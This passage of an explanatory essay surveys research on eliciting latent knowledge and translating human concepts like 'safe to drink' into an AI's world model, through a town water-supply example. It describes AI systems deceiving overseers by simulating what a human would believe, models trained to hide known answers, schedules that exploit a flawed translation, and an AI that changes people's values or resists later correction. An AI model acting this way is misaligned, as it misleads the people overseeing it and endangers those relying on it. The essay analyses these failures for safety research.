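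The Alignment Research Center's next approach, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (late 2022), avoids asking for c. It starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault. Researchers explain, in terms of the network's internal workings, why it predicts a diamond on camera in those cases. When it next predicts one, they check whether the same explanation applies. Normally the pictures match from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation would not apply if a thief had put up a photograph of the diamond, because the pictures would then match for a different reason.

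This method depends less on the AI's ontology than the earlier proposals did. The manager needs only a collection of nights when the readings were normal and the water was safe, not a translation of "safe". The method would probably catch a schedule that sent clean well water past the gauges while the town drank from a dirty main, but it might well miss the solvent. In the solvent week, turbidity is low because the water is clear, and chlorine is normal because the plant added the usual dose, so the explanation for the readings has not changed. The method detects interference with the connection between the vault and the camera, but the gauges have no such firm connection to whether the water is safe to drink.

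It also needs a definition of "explanation", which has been hard to find. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, speaking for himself, writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

The main effort has gone into estimating how a network behaves without relying on samples of its behaviour, a goal that the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out for 2025. If an AI approves a contaminated schedule on one night in a million, a test on 1,000 random nights has only a 0.1% chance of including such a night. An estimate derived from the network's weights would not depend on the test including one. The Center conjectures that, for every type of network, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling when averaged over random networks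 of that type. One of its best results so far is a method for estimating the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights, and it has launched a public contest to improve on its methods for these networks. Trained networks are harder because a method has to discover the structure that training gives them. In an earlier study of rare outputs from small language models, the Center's method beat plain sampling but not a search for inputs that produce the rare output.

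In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's new executive director describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he considers less than 50% likely. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

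The manager's problem would remain even if the programme succeeded. An estimator of how often the AI approves a contaminated schedule needs a definition of "contaminated" that it can apply to the AI's outputs or to states of the world. The Center's researcher lists such a definition among the programme's ingredients and considers it the most neglected.

### Looking for truth without labels

Researchers have also tried to read knowledge directly out of language models. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes for a given input. Training a probe usually requires labels, which again raises the problem of who supplies them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train one without labels.

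Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps.

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last.
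4. Fit a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", with the smallest possible loss.

For each question, the loss is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises a pair of probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, since otherwise a probe could answer 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. One that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 1 and 0 has none. The loss doesn't indicate which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored whichever reading was more accurate.

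They tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of these sets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often. Probes trained with correct labels reached 83.7%, so the models' activations contained a good deal of information that the unsupervised method missed.

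Burns and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to a reporter's job. They began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, hoping the model would imitate the errors. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that model at least, the activations still held the right answer when the output was wrong.

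### The most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies the method's consistency conditions. This contradicts the argument for the method, which was that few features of a network besides truth would satisfy them. For any rule h that assigns each question q a 1 or 0, the probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) has zero loss, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

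In particular, h(q) could be the answer the manager would give. Her opinions about a statement and its negation are consistent too, so the loss can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or even that a simple probe could represent the manager's answers, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments with three language models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

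In the first experiment, researchers asked whether film reviews were positive and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many had instead learned to identify the added word perfectly. Only a probe's random starting values determined which feature it learned.

In a more realistic version, each prompt described Alice as an expert whose judgement everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review's content. In a third experiment, the prompts described Alice's views only in general terms, with the same description every time. On the texts her views concerned, almost half the probes still learned what Alice would say. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when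 the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

The methods seem to find whatever stands out most in the activations. Two standard techniques for grouping data, neither of which tests for consistency, made the same mistakes, and one of them gave much the same answers as contrast-consistent search. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. The probes did well in the original tests, where truth was prominent. When a model has to keep track of what a person believes, those beliefs may be more prominent than the truth. An AI whose schedules succeed by satisfying the manager would have good reason to keep track of the manager's beliefs.

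Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that this confusion between a model's knowledge and a simulated character's will persist in more sophisticated methods that use no labels. Their experiments don't cover methods that add another source of information, such as a few labels known to be right.

### Models trained to hide what they know

To test a reporter, experimenters need a model whose answers differ from its knowledge in a way they control. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) trained language models to answer wrongly in marked contexts. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the right answers from the models' activations even when their outputs were wrong. This is better evidence than the misleading prompts gave, because the errors are systematic. But the experimenters trained these errors into models that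 could already answer correctly, so the right answers may be easier to find than in a model that had never needed to put them into words.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a version of Taboo. The model gives hints about a secret word without ever using it, and the word appears in neither its training data nor its prompt. They tried to recover the word using methods that rely only on the model's outputs and methods that use its internals. One of the internal methods reads a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, to find which words already have a high probability. Both approaches worked. Since the hints alone were enough to reveal the word, the experiment doesn't show that looking inside the model is necessary. There would be no such hints in a case like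 the solvent that no gauge detects.

More recent methods produce sentences instead of a probability. *Split Personality Training* describes two of them, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations. The paper's own method instead trains a second personality within the model, with direct access to the model's internal states, because earlier evidence suggested that models explain their own computations better than other models can.

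A decoder that can answer any question about an AI's activations is very close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind, and it has the same problem. The engineers would have to train it on activations whose meaning they already knew. After training on enough nights labelled "safe" and "unsafe", it could have learned to describe either the water or what a person would conclude from the gauges, and its answers would sound equally fluent in both cases. A second personality might have an advantage if it draws on the same internal states that the model uses for its predictions, but it still learns how to answer from examples that somebody marked as correct.

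### When the concept is already there

All these experiments use questions to which people know the answers. *MechELK* (2026), for example, tests its method on Llama 3 and Mistral models with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions and 1,200 factual questions put to models trained to answer wrongly. Its main score is the share of answers that match what people know to be true, so a reporter that simulated a well-informed person could get full marks. A high score shows that a method can recover true answers when a model's output is false, but not whether those answers come from the model's own knowledge or from a simulation of what people know.

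Experimenters can tell the two apart by withholding information from the labeller. In the town, they could train a reporter on the manager's labels, which she bases on the gauges, and commission full chemical analyses without telling her. They would then test the reporter on the nights when the analyses found solvent. A direct translator would output "unsafe", while a human simulator would output "safe". *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a small version of this experiment in a simulated grid. A diamond sits on a plate that measures weight, two cameras record the colour in front of them, and a robot can push coloured rocks around before a robber arrives. The training cases would include only readings that are not misleading, and the test cases would include rocks of the right colour and weight in the diamond's place. The Center expects this to be fairly easy, because a human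 simulator has no obvious advantage over a direct translator in such a small world. Success would therefore reveal little about an AI for which the translation is much longer than a description of the manager.

Using language models also makes the tests easier because these models, like the systems in much of the evidence for convergence, learned from human text, whereas the AI in the town learned only from gauges and valves. Finding a human concept such as "true" in a language model is therefore not very surprising.

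There is no obvious way to apply any of these methods to a distinction that people lack. If the AI separates two kinds of water that no chemist has told apart, there are no labelled examples to train a decoder on and no correct answers to score it against. Researchers who taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters got round this by checking whether the players' moves began to match AlphaZero's. The manager could similarly check whether a new concept helped her predict readings or hospital admissions. But any concept that predicted well would pass that test, including one that the pumping station's AI had never used.

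## Why are concepts that carry value hardest to translate?

If the engineers mistranslate "chlorine level", the manager will notice because her forecasts of tomorrow's readings will be wrong, but they can mistranslate "safe to drink" without making any forecast wrong. She also wants the AI to keep the water safe. When it plans the town's pumping, it will look for schedules that count as safe under the translation, including those that count as safe only because the translation is wrong.

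### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that people's values depend on the hidden variables of their own world models. The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. People value things like trees, cars and other people's happiness. They infer these from light and sound, so their utility is a function of latent variables.
2. They care about the real values of these variables, not their own estimates. Someone who wants strangers to be happy doesn't just want them to look happy.
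3. Their utility therefore depends on things they may never find out, such as whether a person who went missing ten years ago is living a good life.
4. The variables belong to a person's model, and nothing guarantees that the world contains anything that matches them. Someone might value the happiness of ghosts.
5. So an AI with a better model may have nothing to put into the person's utility function.

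The AI will predict badly if it uses the manager's model, but if it uses its own, her utility may be undefined.

The AI can't solve this problem by showing people pictures of possible futures and asking which they prefer, because they would rank a future with a hidden massacre as highly as one without it. Asking them to rank its actions fails too, because they can't predict all the effects, and some actions won't fit into their models at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's. Watching what people do isn't enough either. Their choices depend only on their estimates, and the AI can't learn from those choices how much people value things that the choices never affect.

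According to Wentworth, someone can value things she has never thought about because she never has to calculate her total utility. Suppose the manager's utility is a sum with one term for each household. To decide whether to flush the main on Mill Street, she needs to compare only the terms for Mill Street. But an AI that reschedules every pump changes nearly all the terms at once, and she can't compare them all without help.

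Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), gives an example of a variable that turns out to be several things rather than nonexistent. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that modelled all the links between these problems might have no variable for depression. It could fall back on the cruder human model, but would then treat people less effectively. Worse, it could try to convince people that depression had been cured.

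Demski doubts that the AI should always look for the most faithful translation, because there may not be a good one. He suggests asking instead whether the person whose model contains the variable would judge that the AI's estimate tracks the truth about it. You might trust a leading psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed someone is more than your own, even if you don't understand the psychiatrist's theory of depression. In the manager's case, this means applying total trust to one of her own latent variables.

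That condition is stated entirely within her model, so the AI doesn't need a variable that matches hers. It only needs to produce a number that she has reason to believe follows her variable. Agreement with her own estimates can't be that reason, since an AI could achieve it by fooling her. The condition defines success without requiring her to understand the AI's ontology, but building something that meets it is still the problem of training an honest reporter.

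Demski also reworks the example of the ghosts. Suppose you explain nearly all your values, including honesty, hard work and not murdering your relatives, by saying that they please the ghosts of your ancestors. If you then learn that there are no ghosts, you have more to decide than whether to worry about their happiness. You could keep all these values without the explanation, drop everything that depended on it, or try to work out which values you would have held anyway. An AI might predict which you would do, but you might not trust your own reaction and might want help thinking it through.

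Readers of Demski's post disagreed about how serious this is. One thought that most of a person's values don't depend on any single variable, so they would carry on much as before. Another pointed out that a person who lights incense for ghosts may also like incense or want to fit in with the neighbours, so it isn't clear what the AI should preserve.

### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

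de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies the same problem in a single agent that replaces its model with a better one. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

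His method applies to models with a finite list of states. Each act changes the state with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. T₀ˣ is the old model's table of transition probabilities under act x, and A₀ is its table of observation probabilities. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the corresponding tables for the new model. Both models have the same acts and observations.

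The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that goes the other way. It chooses them together so that these approximations are as close as possible, as measured by relative entropy:

T₁ˣ ≈ ψ T₀ˣ φ and T₀ˣ ≈ φ T₁ˣ ψ, for every act x

A₁ ≈ A₀ φ and A₀ ≈ A₁ ψ

The first approximation means that you can start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an act there, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

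new utility of s′ = Σ φ(s | s′) × U(s), summed over every old state s

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at one of the ends. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of the search was as follows:

| New location | Old location |
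|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right-hand end gets a utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, which is what one would hope for.

Now suppose the agent's goal had been to stand at old location 3. The same map gives new location 4 a utility of 1 and new location 3 a utility of 0.496. In the old corridor, location 3 was both one step from the right-hand end and two steps from the left-hand end. Only new location 4 should count if the programmers cared about the distance from the right, and only new location 3 if they cared about the distance from the left. The old goal didn't specify which distance mattered, and the method returns a compromise that matches neither intention.

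The result can be even more arbitrary. Suppose the manager's model has two reservoirs, one clean and one containing a solvent that takes decades to cause disease. No gauge can tell them apart, and a valve switches the town from one to the other. The AI's new model also has two states, 5 and 9, and turning the valve swaps them. Two maps fit perfectly. One matches 5 with the clean reservoir and 9 with the contaminated one, and the other does the reverse. A search from a random starting point could return either, and which one it returns determines whether the manager should turn the valve. De Blanc requires that the map not depend on how anyone labels the states, but here only the labels distinguish the clean reservoir from the contaminated one.

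In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy describes an approach that would help. She thinks of a person as a learner with many hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis comes with its own map into a fixed but loosely specified model, in which the person's values are defined. The map has to respect the effects of acts and send the starting state to the starting state. If the manager knows that the town began on the clean reservoir, and the AI knows that it began in state 5, this rules out the reversed map. Kosoy would have the AI use the person's hypotheses as well as their values. The AI could still outperform the person because it would have extra instruments, including a computer. She leaves open what such an AI could be sure of learning when two hypotheses predict the same observations.

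De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also returns the best available map even when that map is poor, though the remaining mismatch could serve as a warning.

### Borderline cases, new distinctions and strong optimisation

Even a good general method for matching models would still have trouble with the word "safe". Suppose everyone in town calls water safe if a day's supply has a one in a billion chance of making someone ill, and unsafe if the chance is one in a hundred. Today the AI correctly puts the chance at 1 in 50,000. The manager could know this and still not know whether to call the water safe, because nobody has ever decided where in that range safety ends. A translation that draws the line at 1 in 10,000 makes today's water safe and one that draws it at 1 in 100,000 makes it unsafe, yet both could fit every label anyone has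 ever given.

She might compromise by giving "safe" a probability of 0.5. With the earlier values for supplying the water (1 if it is safe and −2 if it is not), the expected value of supplying it would be −0.5, so she would shut it off. In a town of 10,000 people, she would cut off everyone's water to prevent an expected one-fifth of an illness. A probability is wrong here because she has nothing left to find out. She would do better to value the number of illnesses directly, but then she would have to decide how many illnesses justify a day without water, a decision she had avoided by using the word "safe".

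The conditions for a natural latent don't determine a boundary either. If risks vary smoothly from day to day, a sharp line through the middle of them is hard to recover from only part of the evidence, just as the majority result was hard to recover from only some of the tosses when a coin was close to fair.

The AI may also divide "safe" into parts that people would value differently. Suppose it distinguishes clean water from water with a harmless mineral that makes people slightly calmer, and the manager has always called both safe. Some people might welcome the calming water, and others might regard supplying it as drugging the town without consent. Suppose also that clean water is worth 1 and unsafe water −2, and that the AI gives clean water a probability of 0.6, calming water 0.3 and unsafe water 0.1. Supplying the water then has an expected value of 0.7 if calming water is worth as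 much as clean water, and −0.2 if it is as bad as unsafe water.

De Blanc's method would map both kinds of water to "safe" and value them equally. Since it values each new state at an average of old values, it can never treat something new as better than the best old state or worse than the worst. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help because it applies only to probabilities. The manager could require the two new values, weighted by probability, to average to her old value of 1 for "safe". But clean water is twice as likely as calming water, so 1.5 for clean water and 0 for calming water would meet this requirement as well as 1 for both.

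She may not be able to put the two kinds on one scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions don't account for the possibility that values are incommensurable. For instance, she might consider neither kind of water better, and still consider neither better after the taste of one improves slightly. If she had valued them equally at first, she would now prefer the improved one.

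Optimisation makes small errors in a translation much more dangerous. Suppose the translation is right about 999 schedules in every 1,000. The ones it gets wrong skip an expensive treatment step but still count as safe, so they score higher than all the others. This is the chance that the highest-scoring schedule is one of the bad ones:

| Schedules the AI compares | Chance that the winner is unsafe |
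|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

An inspector who checked schedules at random would find the translation 99.9% accurate. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, and Demski takes it to show that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. One of his readers found it odd to talk about approximating human values, since they may be too fuzzy to provide a precise target. But the bad schedules in this example aren't borderline, so fuzziness doesn't make them acceptable.

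A *quantilizer*, which Demski discusses in *Learning Normativity*, limits the damage by optimising less. It starts from a trusted source of options, such as the schedules the town's engineers would ordinarily write, and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction. If 0.1% of these schedules are bad and the AI picks from the top 10%, the chance of a bad one is at most 1%. If it picks from the top 1%, the chance can be as high as 10%. The town also gives up any schedule its engineers would never have written, and it may have been using an AI to find such schedules.

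An AI could also score higher by changing what people mean, for example by persuading the town to call slightly contaminated water safe. Demski considers having the AI serve the manager's values as they are at each moment, so that it gains nothing from changing them later. Its goal would then change whenever her values did. If it instead served the values she had when she switched it on, it might resist her later attempts to correct it.

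### Could all capable learners share a concept of good?

Translation would be much easier if goodness were a natural abstraction, a concept that any capable learner would form. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), davidad, who works on formal verification tools, argues that goodness is one. Gabriel, who works on coordinating people to slow AI progress, argues that nobody has found such an abstraction.

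Davidad thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models began to grasp what it is to be good instead of merely mirroring human values. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become good at strategy involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. He compares the models to a student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in exams. He accepts that they often try to deceive their users, and blames this on how companies train them to write code and on the hostile instructions many applications give them.

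Gabriel thinks that human morality works only close to ordinary experience and fails badly outside it. He thinks language models are even more confused, since their moral answers contradict one another depending on the prompt. He also thinks they can learn our understanding of good more easily than they can learn what is good. If goodness were a natural concept like the integral, he would expect it to have a standard definition by now, and whole classes of moral problems to have been solved. Davidad replies that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined integrals.

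Testing these claims against the conditions for a natural latent requires specifying the observables. Suppose they are the verdicts of two halves of humanity on some act. General moral opinion is then close to a natural latent, because either half's verdicts reveal it and it explains why they agree. A model that predicts human text well should have a variable for it. But davidad's concept of good is supposed to correct human opinion. If it condemns only some of the acts that both halves approve of, it can't be recovered from either half's verdicts, so it isn't redundant. With these observables, the theorem supports Gabriel, because the concept it guarantees is our understanding of good.

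Davidad's argument would be stronger with different observables. He describes goodness as good behaviour in settings where many agents act for many different people. One observable could be how well various rules work among traders, and the other how well they work within families. If a single principle explained what the two had in common, and one could work it out from either, then any learner that explained both would need that principle, whether or not it had read human opinions. Gabriel denies that such a principle exists. He thinks morality is several concepts that people happen to bundle together.

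Neither of them offers decisive evidence. People's failure to solve their moral problems shows that the concept is hard to find, but it could still exist. Answers that change with the prompt are more relevant, because one should be able to recover a redundant concept from any adequate description of a case. A reader of the dialogue adds that earlier versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, gave more moralistic answers about drug use when asked in Russian. This suggests that the model has a variable for what a particular community thinks is good, but it could also have a better concept that it doesn't reliably use.

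In the "emergent misalignment" experiments that davidad cites, training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. This suggests that one internal variable affects behaviour in many areas. But a variable for how a helpful assistant behaves, which davidad himself distinguishes from goodness, would have the same effect. Much of his confidence comes from long conversations with the models, which he admits should make some people suspicious. Gabriel objects that people adapt to whatever they spend their time talking to, and that intelligence doesn't protect them from this.

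Sharing a concept with an AI would not be enough to make it safe. Another reader notes that a model may have the concept of "good" without being guided by it, and that a group of models with good aims can still do harm together.

### Taking an AI's word about right and wrong

Even if an AI judged moral questions better than the manager, she might hesitate to take its word on whether to supply the calming water. In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills argued that an ordinary adult has strong reasons not to rely on what others say about morality, even if they are experts, although she allowed that there are probably exceptions. Philosophers who share this view, known as pessimists, argue variously that a person who defers may not understand why the act is wrong, may lack the feelings that ought to go with the belief, or may give up some autonomy.

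In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch defends deference by arguing that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. If the manager is right about 70% of hard moral questions and an adviser is right about 90%, following the adviser cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. So on his view, deferring is sometimes morally required. He agrees that there is something odd about deferring, but thinks he can explain the oddness without giving up his defence.

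Moral deference seems odd, perhaps partly because it concerns what one ought to do rather than what is the case. But *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* points out that people happily defer about etiquette, logic and which legal defence to use, so this can't be the whole explanation. It also notes that moral deference seems to be a necessary part of growing up.

*Moral Testimony under Oppression* (2017) concludes that people who are uncertain and believe someone else is more reliable are obliged not to defer, even though these look like ideal conditions for Enoch's argument. One reason to take this conclusion seriously is that an unjust society can teach people to doubt their own judgement and overrate that of others.

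The manager has a similar difficulty with an AI, because she has no good way to arrive at a figure like 90%. She can check its verdicts only on moral questions whose answers she already knows, and a system that had merely learned her opinions would do equally well on those. Lange would defer to a system only in the domain where tests have validated it, but it is hard to see how to test a system's answers to disputed moral questions.

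The formal theory of deference doesn't directly apply either, because in it the manager keeps her own utilities and defers only about which world is actual. One could add moral claims to the description of each world, so that she has a credence in "it is wrong to supply calming water without consent". Total trust would then make sense for these claims. But this assumes that there are moral facts for the AI to be right about, and some philosophers take our unease about moral deference as a sign that we don't really believe in such facts.

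Two papers argue that people should make some decisions themselves even when an AI would decide well. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, bases this on the claim that artificial agents lack conscious experience, and that this affects their relationships with people and their responsibility for what they do. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. On this view, having a machine make it would be an injustice even if human experts agreed with the result.

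The earlier account of delegation places no value in itself on who makes the choice, but such a value is easy to add. On an ordinary morning after the storm example, the manager expected to gain 0.15 by letting the AI handle notices. If she values having a person make the decision at more than 0.15, she should keep it.

These arguments count more clearly against delegating than against deferring. The manager could adopt the AI's moral verdict and sign the order herself. But she might not own the decision if she doesn't understand the reasons for it, which is what worries pessimists about deference.

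### Learning from feedback that may be wrong

So far the manager has either been the authority on what "safe" and "good" mean or deferred to the AI. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski proposes that an AI should learn these concepts from people without treating anything they say as final. He compares this to how children learn a language. They hear sentences with mistakes, rules with exceptions and corrections that are sometimes wrong, yet nearly all learn to speak correctly, and some end up writing better than their teachers. Rulebooks and speakers' judgements are evidence of what correct English is, but neither defines it.

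An AI that learned this way would need to accept uncertain feedback. Suppose the manager labels a morning "probably unsafe". In a *Jeffrey update*, the AI sets its probability that the morning was unsafe to a number she chooses, such as 0.8, whatever it believed before. With *virtual evidence*, she specifies only how strong her evidence is, for example that it multiplies the odds by four. That would move an AI from 0.2 to 0.5, or from 0.5 to 0.8. Virtual evidence is easier for her to give correctly, because she doesn't have to know what else the AI has taken into account.

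Uncertainty alone can't correct a bias that affects all her labels in the same way. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* explains that the AI must also be able to reinterpret the labels. It might learn that her feedback is worse just before lunch, or that people sometimes mean "bad" when they call something "weird". After someone discovers the solvent, the AI could treat years of "safe" labels as evidence that the water had passed the laboratory's tests, instead of discarding them or continuing to believe that the water had been harmless.

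That freedom is also a risk, since an AI could interpret feedback in ways people would reject. Feedback on answers also can't distinguish an AI that has learned the concept from one that has learned to predict the feedback, as with the direct translator and the human simulator. Demski therefore wants people to be able to give feedback on how the AI reaches its answers. For example, the manager could tell the AI that predicting her label is the wrong way to decide whether the water is safe.

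The standard way to do this with probabilities is to delete the bad hypothesis, which can backfire. Suppose the AI is considering three ways to answer her questions:

| Way of answering | Before | After deleting the first |
|---|---|---|
| Predict her label from the gauges | 0.4 | 0 |
| Predict her label from the gauges and the laboratory results | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Work out whether the water is harmful | 0.3 | 0.5 |

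The second way has the same fault as the first, but it is now more probable because the remaining probabilities have to add up to 1. The AI should have learned to distrust everything that works by predicting her label. To learn that, it needs beliefs about what makes a hypothesis good or bad, and those beliefs could be mistaken too. If a separate part of the system held them, her feedback would never correct that part. Demski wants one learner that accepts feedback about every part of itself. As a proof of concept, he sketches a quantilizer that also learns its value function, its trusted source of options and how strongly to optimise.

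Demski warns that people would need powerful tools for seeing how the AI thinks to give this kind of feedback, and that the AI would have to interpret it in good faith from the start. The first condition is a particular problem for the manager. She can't object to a step in the AI's reasoning unless she knows what the step means, and the AI reasons in the unnamed variables she needed translated.
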